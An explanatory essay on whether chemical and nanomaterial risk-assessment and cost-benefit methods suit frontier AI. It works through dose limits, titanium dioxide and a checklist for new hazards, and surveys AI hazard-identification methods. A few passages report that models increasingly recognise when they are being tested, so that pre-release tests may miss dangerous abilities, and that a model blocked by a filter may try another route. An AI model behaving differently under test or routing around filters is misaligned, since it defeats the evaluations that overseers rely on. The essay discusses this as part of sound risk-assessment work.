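# Do existing risk assessment and cost-benefit methods suit AI systems with unprecedented capabilities?

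## What risk assessment and cost-benefit analysis do

Risk assessment estimates which harms a product or activity can cause, how likely each one is and how severe it would be. Cost-benefit analysis weighs those harms against the benefits, usually in money, and calculates the total. Governments use both methods to decide how much of a chemical may stay in drinking water, how much radiation a nuclear worker may receive, or whether a medicine may go on sale. Both methods were developed for hazards that people already had data on, such as toxicity tests on animals, measurements of workers' exposure, and records of pumps and valves that had failed many times.

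Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time and the systems built on them. It has much less of a track record because each generation of models can do things the previous one could not. Whether the older methods suit such systems matters most when a developer decides whether to release a finished model, release it with restrictions or hold it back. The developer must choose before anyone has seen what the public will do with the model. If the methods fit, the developer can draw on some fifty years of practice, and outsiders can check its work against familiar rules. If they fit only partly, people may trust an assessment more than its evidence warrants because it looks like the ones for chemicals.

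### Four steps, and a decision that comes after them

In the 1970s US agencies fought repeatedly over saccharin, asbestos, formaldehyde and other substances. Different agencies drew very different risk estimates from the same studies, as Miranda Bogen recounts in *What if AI systems are the forever chemicals of our time?*, because they filled the gaps in the data with different assumptions. Industry sued, and so did public-interest groups. Congress asked for a study, and the result was the National Research Council's *Risk Assessment in the Federal Government* (1983), which divides the assessment of a risk into four steps:

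- *Hazard identification*: does the substance cause a given kind of harm at all?
- *Dose-response assessment*: how does the chance of that harm change with the amount a person receives?
- *Exposure assessment*: how much do people receive, before or after any controls?
- *Risk characterization*: what kind of risk results, how large is it, and how uncertain is the estimate?

In risk assessment, a hazard is anything that can cause harm, regardless of how likely the harm is. A sealed drum of solvent is a hazard, and the risk it poses depends on how likely someone is to open it, how much they would breathe in and what that amount does to a human body. The last step, estimating the risk, therefore needs at least rough estimates of both the dose-response relation and the exposure.

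All four steps belong to risk assessment. Risk management is choosing what to do about the result, and it can legitimately consider costs, technical feasibility, law and politics. The National Research Council urged agencies to keep the two apart in their thinking and in their documents. It opposed proposals from several reformers of the time to house them in separate organisations, because distant assessors would respond more slowly to the regulators who needed their work, and reorganising would add nothing to what was known about the chemicals. At the time, scientists had definitely linked fewer than 30 agents to cancer in humans, and had tested about 7,000 of more than five million known substances for whether they cause it.

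The committee also recognized that assessment is never purely factual. Where evidence is missing, assessors have to choose how to fill the gap, and that choice may rest on policy as well as science. The committee recommended that assessors record each such choice and the reason for it, and that independent scientists review the major assessments. This advice applies to AI with little change. Bogen points out that when a developer argues that its model is fit for release, outsiders often cannot tell how far the choice of test predetermined the conclusion. The problem is worse when the company running the assessment stands to profit from the release.

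### A limit worked out in numbers

Suppose toxicologists feed a chemical to groups of rats for most of their lives, each group at a different dose. Rats given 50 milligrams per kilogram of body weight a day do no worse than the undosed control group, but rats given the next higher dose develop liver damage. The highest dose without observed harm is then 50 milligrams per kilogram a day, and a regulator can use it to set a limit for people.

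*Reference Dose (RfD)* (1993), by the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), describes the usual procedure of dividing that dose by uncertainty factors, which allow for what the tests could not show. One factor of 10 covers the possibility that humans are more sensitive than rats. Another factor of 10 covers variation among humans, some of whom are ill, old or unusually susceptible.

limit = 50 / (10 × 10) = 0.5 mg per kg a day

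For a 70 kg adult, that comes to 35 milligrams a day. Assessors divide by further factors of 10 when the evidence is weaker. If the rats had received the chemical for only 90 days, the assessor would divide by 10 again, giving 0.05 milligrams per kilogram a day. If every dose in the experiment had caused some harm, the assessor would have only a lowest harmful dose to work from and would divide by another 10. Assessors may also adjust the result by judgment, for instance when a study used an exceptionally large number of animals.

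The next step is to compare people's exposure with the dose that left the rats unharmed. If people take in 0.1 mg per kg a day, their exposure is 500 times lower than that dose, well beyond the required factor of 100. If they take in 1 mg, it is only 50 times lower, but this does not automatically lead to a ban. The EPA treats the limit as an estimate whose uncertainty may span a factor of ten, so a dose slightly above it is not certain to hurt anyone and a dose slightly below it is not certain to be safe. When exposure exceeds the limit, the risk manager goes back to the data and also weighs the chemical's benefits.

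The EPA concedes that the factor of ten seems to have been chosen rather arbitrarily at first. Later analyses of toxicity data gave it some support, and some of the agency's scientists, though not all, see further support in the absence of widespread effects in exposed populations. An uncertainty factor thus summarises experience with many other chemicals in many other animals. Dividing by ten means much less when there is no such experience with similar hazards. Assessors have had to worry about this even with nanomaterials, although these are also chemicals.

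### Where the data run out

Dividing by 100 makes sense only if some dose is harmless. The threshold model assumes this, and for most kinds of poisoning there is a good biological reason to accept it. Many cells in an organ do the same job, and a poison has to disable a large number of them before the organ fails. Cancer may work differently, because a few molecular events in a single cell could be enough to start a tumour. In that case, every dose carries some chance of harm. The linear no-threshold model assumes that the added risk is proportional to the dose, all the way down to zero, so halving the dose halves the added risk.

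The linear and threshold models can both fit the same animal experiment yet predict very different risks at low doses. Suppose a second invented chemical, at 100 mg per kg a day, causes tumours in an additional 10% of animals compared with the control group. A million people receive 0.5 mg per kg a day, which is 200 times less. Leaving aside differences between species, the linear model predicts an added risk of 10% / 200 = 0.05%, or 500 extra cancers. A threshold model with a safe dose of, say, 5 mg per kg a day predicts none.

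A study of people exposed to the low dose would settle the matter in principle. In practice the effect is too small to find. About 40% of Americans develop cancer at some point in their lives, according to Texas Public Radio's *Nuclear regulator prepares to abandon a decades-old radiation safety rule* (2026), so researchers would have to tell a rate of 40% from one of 40.05%. By the ordinary formula for comparing two groups, with a 5% chance of a false alarm and an 80% chance of catching a real effect, they would need

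2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.4 × 0.6 / 0.0005² ≈ 15 million people

in each group, all with well-measured exposure and otherwise similar lives. Nobody will run that study. An agency that has to act anyway picks a model in advance and applies it to every similar case, unless someone brings good evidence for an exception. In its work on air pollutants the EPA calls such choices default options, and a later report from the National Academies stresses that they are guidelines from which the agency may depart when it evaluates a particular substance.

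The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses US reactors, has been in a public dispute for the past year and a half over one such default, the linear no-threshold model for radiation. In May 2025 President Trump ordered the commission to reconsider the model and to consider fixed limits instead. The commission's July 2026 proposal keeps the model. Mondaq's *NRC Proposes Overhaul Of Radiation Protection Framework* (2026) reports the commission's view that there is no scientific support for a fixed dose below which radiation counts as safe. Reason's *Nuclear Regulatory Commission Ignores Trump's Order To Revise Radiation Exposure Limits* (2026) presents the opposing case, citing Idaho National Laboratory researchers who found that studies have generally not shown statistically significant harm below 10,000 millirem delivered at low dose rates (a chest X-ray is about 2 millirem).

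That finding is weaker than it sounds, because at the lowest doses, studies of realistic size would miss the effect even if the linear model were exactly right. The commission's position also has a weakness. The commission admits that the model's accuracy is limited at very low doses, and defends it partly because it has found no suitable alternative. The lack of an alternative is a fair reason to keep using the model as a default, but a poor reason to believe that it is accurate.

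The Idaho team recommends a limit of 5,000 millirem a year for workers, the same as the commission's existing limit. For the public, it would allow 500, up from 100 now. Much of the practical argument is about doses below the limit, where the commission has for about fifty years required operators to keep exposure "as low as reasonably achievable". The new proposal would drop that requirement and keep the linear model. Under the 1983 distinction, this would change risk management but not the scientific default.

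### Adding up costs and benefits

Risk assessors commonly treat a risk as the size of a harm multiplied by its probability. Cost-benefit analysis extends the multiplication to everything that might follow from a decision, good or bad:

expected net benefit = p₁v₁ + p₂v₂ + … + pₙvₙ

Each p is the probability of an outcome and each v is its value, positive for gains and negative for losses. The analyst computes the sum for every option, including doing nothing, and, other things being equal, prefers the option with the highest total.

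A filter that cuts the million people's exposure to the second chemical by four fifths would cost $300 million. Under the linear model, it would prevent 400 of the 500 cancers. If the analyst values each prevented case at $2 million (for deaths, the corresponding figure is the value of a statistical life), the benefit is $800 million and the net benefit is $500 million. Under the threshold model, the filter would prevent no cancers, for a net loss of $300 million. Whether the filter is worth its cost therefore depends on the default model, which was chosen two steps earlier for lack of data.

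The formula can account for some of this doubt. Let q be the probability that the linear model is right. The expected net benefit, in millions of dollars, is then 800q − 300, so the filter is worth buying if q exceeds 37.5%. An analyst can decide whether to buy it by defending a value for q, or just the claim that q is well above or below 37.5%. Car insurers can defend their probabilities because they have data from millions of past policies. Reactor engineers can partly defend theirs by using probabilistic risk assessment, which estimates the chance of a rare accident from the failure rates of parts.

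Sometimes no such defence is available, because one group of competent scientists puts q at 10%, another puts it at 90%, and no feasible experiment would change either estimate. Using the midpoint of 50% gives an expected gain of $100 million, which reflects neither group's view. The chemical case is a mild form of deep uncertainty, a state in which analysts cannot agree on the possible outcomes, their probabilities or the right model. It is mild because everyone agrees that the harm is cancer. The problem is worse when analysts disagree about which outcomes are possible, because leaving an outcome off the list has the same effect on the sum as assuming that it cannot happen.

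A total also doesn't show who bears the costs and who gets the benefits. The National Research Council attributed part of the bitterness over chemical regulation to costs and benefits falling on different groups, a problem that better estimates would not have solved.

### Frontier AI, and one release decision

*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) notes that most standards for managing AI risks date from a time when AI systems were narrow, each doing one kind of task. A system that reads X-rays, for example, has an intended use, and an assessor can ask how often it fails at that use. A frontier model has many uses, including writing essays, code and laboratory instructions for whoever asks.

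AI abilities also change faster than assessments of them. In February, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) wrote in the *International AI Safety Report* that AI agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year before. By the end of 2026, the strongest models often finished software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. Leading systems had already reached gold-medal performance on International Mathematical Olympiad questions by February, though they still failed at some tasks that look simple.

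Two other developments in the report bear more directly on safety. Several companies added safeguards to models they released in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. It has also become more common for models to distinguish a test from real use, so testing before release may miss a dangerous ability. Toxicology has no real counterpart to this problem, because a rat's response to a dose does not depend on its knowing that it is in a study.

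A new ability does not necessarily bring a new kind of harm. Fraud and malicious software are old, and there is plenty of data on both. But Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" for policymakers. In their account, abilities grow quickly while evidence about their risks arrives slowly, so acting early may entrench measures that do not work, and waiting for proof may leave society exposed.

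Suppose a developer has just finished a model that can hold conversations and can write and run programs, and is deciding whether to release it to the public. The model does both better than anything the company has sold before, and the staff are still finding out what else it can do. The company expects one billion requests a day if it releases the model. Most would be harmless and many useful, so a delay would hurt customers as well as the company. But a harm that follows only one request in a billion would happen about once a day.

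The company could try to follow the four steps from 1983. It can list hazards, starting with those already seen in earlier models. For exposure, it has the forecast of a billion requests but doesn't yet know who would send them or why. Dose-response is harder, because the company would have to choose a measure of dose before it could draw a curve. The dose of a chemical is a mass that can be weighed, but here it might be the number of requests, the length of a conversation or the model's ability.

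## Checking whether an existing method fits a new hazard

Toxicologists have also struggled to choose a measure of dose, even for substances they could weigh, such as nanomaterials. These consist of particles, fibres or layers with at least one dimension under about 100 nanometres (a nanometre is a millionth of a millimetre). At that size a familiar substance can behave differently, because a gram of it has far more surface area than a gram of coarser powder and quantum effects begin to change its physical properties. A regulator could therefore have decades of reassuring data on a chemical and still know little about its smallest particles, and each new generation of frontier AI raises a similar difficulty.

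### Three European opinions

The European Commission asked the Scientific Committee on Emerging and Newly Identified Health Risks (SCENIHR), a group of independent scientists it had set up in 2004, whether existing methods were appropriate for assessing the risks of nanotechnologies. It also asked how assessors should adapt or complete those methods if they were not, and what the major gaps in knowledge were. GreenFacts' *About this Publication on Nanotechnologies* lists all three questions.

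The committee published its answer on 10 March 2006. According to GreenFacts's summary for the Commission, the committee thought that existing methods could assess many of the hazards but perhaps not all. Tests had to deliver the particles in a way that matched real exposure. Besides mass, assessors had to express dose as total surface area, number of particles, or both. The usual ways of estimating environmental exposure also might not be appropriate.

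In 2007 a European Commission committee reviewed the EU's technical guidance for assessing chemicals. It concluded that the existing methods would probably identify the hazards of nanomaterials, but that the guidance on estimating the resulting risk needed changes. Bergeson (2007) reports in *EC Committee Recommends Revisions to Technical Guidance Documents to Address Risk Assessment* that toxicologists had no common rules for nanomaterials, so the committee advised assessing each one separately. It also proposed assessing them in stages, starting with whether people or wildlife could come into contact with the material.

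The most detailed of the three opinions is SCENIHR's *Risk Assessment of Products of Nanotechnologies* (2009). By then an inventory listed almost 800 consumer products whose makers claimed to use nanotechnology. The committee found the existing methods "generally applicable" and kept the four steps from 1983 as a framework. It found problems within the individual steps, and these were much more serious for some steps than for others.

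Hazard identification still worked fairly well. Biologists could look for deaths, slower growth or failed reproduction in animals, as they would with any chemical. Sometimes they could use knowledge of an older hazard to decide where to look. Certain carbon nanotubes are long (over 20 micrometres), thin, stiff and slow to break down, like the more dangerous kinds of asbestos fibre, and experiments showed that they could cause similar inflammation. The committee could not tell whether these nanotubes endangered people, because that also depends on whether anyone inhales them.

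Exposure assessment was much weaker. Instruments could count small particles in workshop air but generally could not distinguish manufactured particles from soot. Nobody knew how fast products released nanomaterials into rivers and soil, and no theory could convert a release rate into a concentration.

One standard shortcut failed outright for particles that dissolve in neither water nor octanol, an oily alcohol. Assessors often measure how an organic chemical divides between the two liquids to predict where it will end up. A chemical that dissolves more readily in octanol tends to stick to sediment and build up in animals. The ratio describes dissolved molecules, so it has no useful meaning for these particles. An assessor who entered a value for it into the usual model would still get a prediction, with no sign of the mistake in the output.

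SCENIHR advised case-by-case assessment because it could find no general rule to use instead. It found that the published data did not support the most obvious candidate, that smaller particles are more reactive and therefore more toxic. Carbon black and titanium dioxide had long been on the market and showed low toxicity. Eight years later, in *Nanomaterials*, Laux, Tentschert and colleagues (2017) pointed to many studies that had found no risk from nanoscale size in itself. An assessor therefore had to check separately whether a material was new and whether it was dangerous.

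### Why mass was a poor measure of dose

A short calculation shows what can go wrong when an assessor relies on mass. A sphere of diameter d has a surface of πd² and a volume of πd³/6. Its mass is the volume times the density ρ, so

surface per gram = πd² / (ρπd³/6) = 6 / (ρd)

Titanium dioxide, the white pigment in most paint, has a density of about 4.2 grams per cubic centimetre. For spheres 250 nanometres across, which is 0.000025 centimetres, the formula gives

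6 / (4.2 × 0.000025) ≈ 57,000 cm² per gram, or 5.7 m²

For spheres 25 nanometres across, it gives 57 m². A gram of this finer powder has ten times the surface area of a gram of the coarser one. It also has a thousand times as many particles, because each has a thousandth of the volume. If one worker inhales the finer powder and another inhales the same mass of the coarser one, their doses are equal by mass but differ by a factor of ten by surface area and a thousand by particle count. Deciding which measure is right requires evidence about harm.

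The evidence for titanium dioxide is in *Occupational Exposure to Titanium Dioxide* (2011), a review in which the US National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health recommends workplace exposure limits. In one experiment, rats that breathed fine titanium dioxide developed lung tumours at 250 milligrams per cubic metre of air, but not at 50 or 10. In a later two-year experiment, rats that breathed ultrafine particles (under 100 nanometres) had significantly more lung cancer at an average of 10 milligrams per cubic metre, 25 times lower than the concentration at which fine particles caused tumours.

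Most of that difference disappears when the dose is measured by surface area instead of mass. If the particles had the two sizes in the calculation above, 250 milligrams of the coarser powder would have a surface area of about 1.4 m², and 10 milligrams of the finer one about 0.57 m², so the factor of 25 would shrink to about 2.5. NIOSH made a more rigorous comparison, using the surface area of the particles in the rats' lungs, and found that the tumour data for both powders fitted a single dose-response curve.

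The agency then recommended limits of 2.4 milligrams per cubic metre for fine titanium dioxide and 0.3 for ultrafine, to keep the added risk of lung cancer below 1 in 1,000 over a working life. *NIOSH Releases Two Guidelines for Titanium Dioxide* (Occupational Health & Safety, 2011) reports that the agency had never before set separate limits for one chemical by particle size. The limits differ by a factor of eight in mass, but they allow nearly the same dose by surface area, at 137 and 171 square centimetres per cubic metre of air for the two example sizes.

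The legal limit at the time was 15 milligrams of titanium dioxide dust per cubic metre, whatever the size of the particles. A factory could have met that limit while its air held more ultrafine dust than the air that gave the rats cancer. Its safety records would have looked normal, because weighing dust doesn't show how fine the particles are.

The evidence has weak points. Toxicologists generally no longer accept inhalation experiments above 100 milligrams per cubic metre, and fine titanium dioxide caused tumours only at 250. NIOSH therefore classed only the ultrafine form as a potential occupational carcinogen, though it cautiously used all the tumour data to set the exposure limits for both forms. Two studies of workers found no relation between exposure and lung cancer, but the agency judged the studies of fine dust too small to confirm or refute the results in rats. Another limitation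 is that surface area is a measure for particles that barely dissolve and have low chemical toxicity. The danger of a stiff fibre also depends on its length.

### Whether the adapted methods were enough

Official policy since then has been to adapt the old methods. Rasmussen, Sayre and colleagues, most of whom work for the European Commission or the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), reviewed the results in July 2025 in *25 years of research and regulation*. The OECD, whose test guidelines allow countries to accept each other's safety data, recommended in 2013 that countries keep their existing legal frameworks for chemicals and adapt them to nanomaterials. EU chemicals law now requires companies to report the shape, surface area and surface treatment of their nanomaterials.

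New test methods took longer. The OECD published a standard way to measure a nanomaterial's surface area in 2022, sixteen years after the European committee said mass was not enough. In 2023 it published a guideline for measuring particle size and a test of how strongly particles repel water, which can be used instead of the octanol ratio.

The European Food Safety Authority found a practical way to organise case-by-case work. Its 2011 guidance, which Laux and colleagues set out in full, sorts nanomaterials in food and packaging into six cases according to what happens to the particles:

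- If the particles dissolve completely before anyone eats the food, the ordinary guidance applies. This covers two of the cases, one for particles that dissolve in the product as sold and one for those that dissolve in the food.
- If the particles stay in the packaging, nobody receives a dose through food, and the assessor can stop there.
- If they dissolve in the gut and the body absorbs none of them first, the assessor can mostly rely on data about the ordinary form of the substance.
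- If they persist and data on the ordinary form exist, toxicologists compare the two forms, starting with how the body handles each and a 90-day feeding study in rodents.
- If they persist and no such data exist, the company has to do the full set of tests, modified for nanomaterials.

An assessor who follows this scheme identifies where the old evidence stops applying and needs new evidence only beyond that point.

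Some of the problems from 2006 are still open. Rasmussen and colleagues report no definitive conclusion on the best measure of dose, and analytical tools still usually cannot distinguish manufactured particles from natural ones in the environment. One chemical can also come in many nanoscale forms, each of which may need its own data. The European Environment Agency's *Nanotechnology*, an earlier and more critical review, said that political decision-makers had yet to address many of the limitations in risk assessment and the shortcomings in legislation.

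Whether adapting existing methods was enough therefore depends on the material and the setting. Adapted methods were enough to set a defensible limit for titanium dioxide in a workshop, where a hygienist can sample the air and the rat studies cover the relevant harm. When a mixture of coated particles washes into a river, these methods cannot yet establish how much is there.

### Five questions to ask before borrowing a method

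The problems with assessing nanomaterials can be turned into a checklist for other new hazards. Each question is about something that chemical risk assessment normally assumes.

1. *Can the assessor list the harms?* For inhaled particles, toxicologists could start with inflammation and tumours. They also found possible harms that were not on the usual list. Some nanoparticles, for example, sped up the clumping of proteins in a test tube, a process that resembles what happens in certain brain diseases. Nobody knew whether the same thing occurs in the body.
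2. *Is there a valid measure of dose?* A valid measure brings different forms of a hazard onto one curve, as surface area did for the rat tumours. A quick check is to rank a few cases by two plausible measures. If the ranking changes, the assessor needs evidence on which measure tracks the harm.
3. *Does past data resemble the future?* Asbestos was a good guide to stiff, long-lasting fibres because the resemblance lay in the properties that cause the damage. Sharing a chemical formula was a much poorer guide.
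4. *Is the worst harm bounded and reversible?* A cancer is not reversible for the patient, but dust in a workshop harms only those who breathe it, and the factory can stop producing it. Insoluble particles loose in a river are much harder to get back.
5. *Can anyone test the hazard safely before use, and does it stay the same under test?* Particles often clump together in the liquid that a laboratory uses, or pick up a coating of proteins from blood. In one study, fullerenes (hollow molecules of carbon) appeared to be toxic until researchers traced the effect to leftover solvent from preparing the sample.

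The consequences of a "no" depend on the question. An assessor with a bad measure of dose can look for a better one and keep the rest of the method. If past data is a poor guide, the assessor can collect new data or report a wider range. An incomplete list of harms is more serious, because no later step will correct it. If the worst harm has no clear limit, a small error in its probability can outweigh everything else in a cost-benefit calculation.

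The fourth question also separates two debates about nanotechnology. While toxicologists measured dust, other people worried that self-copying "nanobots" would turn all matter on Earth into "gray goo". Finding a harmless dose and dividing it by 100 worked for pigments, but nobody could have assessed gray goo that way. Neither fact was evidence about whether gray goo would happen.

### Three AI hazards

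The checklist gives quite different answers for three hazards that people often group under "AI risk": a medical classifier that misreads X-rays, a chatbot that helps criminals commit routine fraud, and a model that can do research unaided and may discover something dangerous.

| Question | Misread X-rays | Routine fraud | Dangerous discoveries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can the assessor list the harms? | Yes | Yes | No |
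| Is there a valid measure of dose? | Yes | Roughly | No |
| Does past data resemble the future? | Yes, at similar hospitals | Partly | Hardly |
| Is the worst harm bounded and reversible? | Bounded, not always reversible | Mostly | Not reliably |
| Can anyone test it safely, and is it stable? | Yes, if the software stays fixed | Partly | Not fully |

Suppose the classifier looks for pneumonia in 100,000 chest X-rays a year, and 2,000 of the patients have it. If it finds 95% of the cases, it misses 100 patients a year. The developer can estimate its detection rate before release, without putting patients at risk, by running it on stored X-rays with known diagnoses. The main danger is a change in conditions. If a hospital buys a new kind of scanner and the classifier then finds only 80% of cases, it will miss 400 patients a year. The hospital can detect the drop by having radiologists recheck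 a random sample of X-rays. Ordinary risk assessment suits this hazard, even though the system is AI and may be new.

Existing methods need some adaptation for fraud. Suppose criminals in one country send a billion scam messages a year and steal $100 million, or 10 cents per message. With a chatbot they might send three times as many. Losses would rise to $300 million if the success rate stayed the same, and to $600 million if the chatbot's better writing doubled it. The analyst's estimate is uncertain by a factor of two, but banks and police already track these losses. Researchers can narrow the range by sending harmless imitations to volunteers, as many employers already do with their staff. Estimates will go out of date as criminals change their methods, but that was also true before chatbots. Banks can refund some of the money, and if a forecast is too low, analysts will see the error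 in the next year's reported losses.

If a model could form a hypothesis, design experiments, run those that need only a computer, and draw conclusions without a scientist, a complete list of harms would have to include the consequences of discoveries that nobody has made yet. The number of requests is a poor measure of dose, for much the same reason that mass was. A single long session might do more to help create a new poison than another million requests for help with homework. A score on a test of research ability could be a better measure, as surface area was. But toxicologists confirmed surface area using tumours in rats, and there is no comparable record of harm for checking the score.

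The other answers also suggest a poor fit. Earlier models needed a scientist to correct them, so the absence of disasters with them is only weak evidence that a model working alone is safe. If the model finds an easy way to make a dangerous substance, anyone who obtains the instructions can copy them, and the company cannot take them back. If a test proves that the model can find such instructions, the test has also created them. The company can instead test the model on safer problems that call for similar skills, but it must then argue that the results also apply to the dangerous ones. It must also consider that the model may recognise the test.

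One system could pose all three hazards. A general model with the right training might read X-rays, write persuasive messages and do research, and a developer that releases it has to assess all three. Ordinary methods are adequate for some uses of even the research model. For instance, if a drug company wants to use it to analyse clinical trials, statisticians can first test it on old trials and count its errors.

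Laux and colleagues report that an EU risk assessment found no harm to people from nanoscale titanium dioxide in sunscreen, at concentrations of up to 25%, because the particles do not pass through the skin. That finding does not extend to powders and sprays, which people might inhale. Inhaling the same substance is a different hazard, so an assessor needs different evidence. A blanket statement about titanium dioxide would therefore be unhelpful, and so would one about whether existing methods suit AI.

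### Where the comparison with particles stops

A toxicologist doesn't have to consider a particle's goals or instructions, because a particle does not adapt or pursue tasks. It may change in water or blood, but for physical reasons, and another particle with the same size and coating will change in the same way under the same conditions. By contrast, an AI model working on a task may try another route when a filter blocks its first attempt. The people using it can also rephrase a request, combine the model with other tools, or look for a harmful use.

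Another difference is how quickly the hazard changes. Standardising a measurement of surface area took sixteen years, which somewhat reduced the quality of assessments, but titanium dioxide did not change during those years. An AI developer may replace its model several times before outside experts agree on how to test the first version.

An AI model is easier to test repeatedly than a chemical. A developer can run thousands of exact copies of a model overnight and give each a slightly different question, whereas a toxicologist who wants to repeat a two-year inhalation study needs new rats and another two years. This advantage is greatest for hazards like misread X-rays, where each trial is harmless and has a known right answer.

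Other writers have compared nanotechnology and AI to draw lessons for regulation. In *Learning from other Domains to Advance AI Evaluation and Testing*, a case study for Microsoft, Dionne sets the upper limit of the nanoscale at 1,000 nanometres, while most regulators use about 100. Rasmussen and colleagues explain that the law needs a sharp limit, although the risk may not change sharply there. A definition of "frontier AI" can be used to determine which developers must do an assessment, but it has the same weakness, because falling just below the limit does not make a model safe.

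In The Conversation's *Navigating the risks and benefits of AI*, Andrew Maynard and a co-author argue that nanotechnology succeeded partly because its developers worked early on with critics, members of the public and experts from other fields. They thought that AI policy in 2023 relied too heavily on company executives and technical specialists. Maynard helped to run the effort that the article praises, as co-chair of a US government working group on the health and environmental effects of nanotechnology, and the European Environment Agency's reviewers were less impressed with how governments had handled the technology. But involving outsiders early is sound advice for the first question on the checklist, because a fraud investigator or a hospital nurse may know of harms that a model's developers would not think to list.

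## Identifying hazards that have no precedent

Asking outsiders makes a list of harms longer, but it doesn't show how much is still missing. Toxicologists seldom have this problem, because they start with a list compiled over more than a century. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) gives liver damage as an example. Many drugs strain the liver, so regulators know to look there. Doctors can recognise the damage from blood tests, and insurers know roughly what it costs. The remaining question about a new drug is how often it causes the damage at a given dose.

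### Why nobody has a complete list for AI

Toxicologists can work from a short list of hazards partly because a drug can only poison a patient through organs that every patient has. A general-purpose AI model has no such fixed set of targets, because it can affect whatever people connect it to or use it for, from a hospital's software to an election.

Developers also can't identify all the ways an AI system might fail by examining its design. Engineers who build a power station choose each part and know its purpose, whereas AI developers adjust billions of internal values until the model fits its training data. Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) conclude in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* that developers therefore have no complete blueprint of how a model works.

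Hazards are even harder to identify when they arise from combinations of a model's properties. If an assessor describes a model by 50 properties, such as skills, fields of knowledge and tools, there are 1,225 pairs and 19,600 sets of three to consider. Spending an hour on each set of three would take one person about ten years of full-time work.

Existing catalogues are a useful start. The MIT AI Risk Repository collects a large number of risks that others have described, although Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) note in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* that many of its entries overlap. But a catalogue can only contain harms that someone has already seen or thought of. Carpenter and colleagues warn of the "Lucretius problem", the writer Nassim Taleb's name for assuming that the worst event on record is the worst that can happen.

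### Tracing pathways in both directions

Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, accept that nobody can list every way in which AI could cause harm. They propose sampling the possibilities systematically, using a method adapted from the nuclear and aerospace industries. Assessors look for risk pathways, chains of events that lead from a property of an AI system to a harm in the world.

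Assessors first write down what the system is, how people will use it and which safeguards it has. They then work through a long classification with four main headings:

- *capabilities*, or what the system can do;
- *domain knowledge*, such as what it knows about biology or computer security;
- *affordances*, meaning the tools, access and surroundings that let it act;
- *impact domains*, the people, institutions and ecosystems that could suffer.

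For each property on the list, assessors hold everything else fixed, imagine the property at the highest level plausible for the system, and ask what harm becomes possible. They consider harms from the system succeeding at a task as well as from failing at it.

When a developer is deciding whether to release a model that can write and run programs, an assessor might start from that ability and work forwards to possible harms. For example, a hospital's programmer could let the model update the software that calculates drug doses. If the model introduces a rounding error, the hospital's tests miss it, and the nurses trust the doses on the screen, some patients will receive too much of a drug.

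The assessor then starts from a harm and works backwards. Thousands of patients in many hospitals receive wrong doses in the same week. Many hospitals would have to acquire the same error at once, which could happen if their programmers all relied on the same model and it repeated its mistake. The forward chain missed this possibility because it followed a single hospital. (Engineers have long drawn such chains as event trees and fault trees.)

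Wisakanto and colleagues also describe mechanisms by which a small harm can grow. In one example, a diagnostic system is slightly biased against a group of patients. The harm adds up over many diagnoses, spreads as other hospitals adopt similar models, and becomes harder to undo as doctors adapt their practice to the system. For every pathway, the assessors record their assumptions, their evidence, and a broad estimate of severity and likelihood.

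This procedure is good at finding harms that come from a system doing its job well, which ordinary accuracy tests tend to miss. It sacrifices depth to do this. Wisakanto and colleagues prefer "a mediocre answer to the right question" to an excellent answer to the wrong one. Assessors can check pairs of properties systematically, but for larger combinations they must rely on threats that someone has already catalogued or can think up. The most detailed entries in the classification are only examples, so assessors must add their own. A hazard that nobody on the team thinks of is left out of the log, which may still look complete if it is long.

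There is little evidence yet on how well the procedure works. Wisakanto and colleagues report praise from expert reviewers, but that doesn't show that assessors find more hazards when they use it. Jackson and colleagues call it robust and defensible, but Wisakanto is a co-author of that paper too. A better test would be to give the same system to several teams, have half of them use the procedure, and compare their lists of hazards with the problems that later came to light.

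### Looking for unsafe interactions

In the hospital example, the software went wrong, but people can also come to harm when every part does what its designers intended. System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is a method for finding this kind of hazard. Nancy Leveson proposed the theory behind it in the early 2000s because older methods focused on failed parts and human errors and worked poorly for complex software. She argued that safety depends on how people, machines and organisations control one another.

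Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024), in *From Silos to Systems*, applied the method to three AI systems. One was a program under development in the Netherlands that predicts serious infections in premature babies, so that clinicians can test for them early. A simplified, invented analysis of such a program shows the four steps:

1. *Define the losses, the hazards and the boundary.* The loss is that a baby dies of a treatable infection. The hazard is that an infected baby goes untested. The boundary takes in whatever the hospital and the developer can control.
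2. *Draw who controls what.* The clinician orders tests, and the laboratory reports the results. The program sends the clinician warnings. Managers decide on staffing and training.
3. *Find the unsafe actions.* For each action in the diagram, analysts ask what would happen if someone took it, left it out or took it at the wrong time. It would be unsafe, for example, for the clinician to order no test while an infection is starting.
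4. *Work out why someone might act that way.* The program has given no warning, and the clinician has come to treat its silence as an all-clear.

The program may be as accurate as its developer promised. A more accurate one might increase the hazard, because the clinician would trust it more when it raises no alert. The hospital could reduce the hazard by always requiring a test for certain symptoms, whatever the program shows.

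Rismani and colleagues also analysed an automatic insulin pump and some image generators that artists use to plan videos. They found that the four steps work for AI but need adapting, more so for an opaque image generator than for a simple statistical formula. They say the method can reveal hazards that build up from several small problems and helps analysts identify who could prevent each one.

The method requires analysts to draw a boundary around the system and agree on what counts as a loss. It is harder to agree on which pictures are harmful than to agree that an airliner should not crash. Once a developer releases a model to millions of people, most of what they do with it falls outside any diagram the developer could draw. The work is also slow. For the insulin pump, the lead researcher met two of the specialists every month for eight months, which is a long time given how fast frontier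 AI changes.

### Writing the story before estimating its probability

Insurers in the United States already have to consider disasters that have never happened. A government terrorism insurance programme asked them what they would lose if a car bomb scattered radioactive caesium from a particular street corner in Atlanta at 11 a.m. on a Tuesday, with a light wind from the southwest. This detail lets a company estimate its losses by looking up which of the buildings and workers it insures are downwind.

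Carpenter and colleagues want to do the same for frontier AI. They divide catastrophic events into those people have observed, those people have only imagined, and those nobody has imagined yet. An agency would write a detailed story about one AI catastrophe and pass it to a separate group of experienced underwriters. They would estimate how likely the event was over a given period and how much damage it would do, taking account of any real events in the meantime. The agency would combine their estimates, publish them with the story, and start on the next story.

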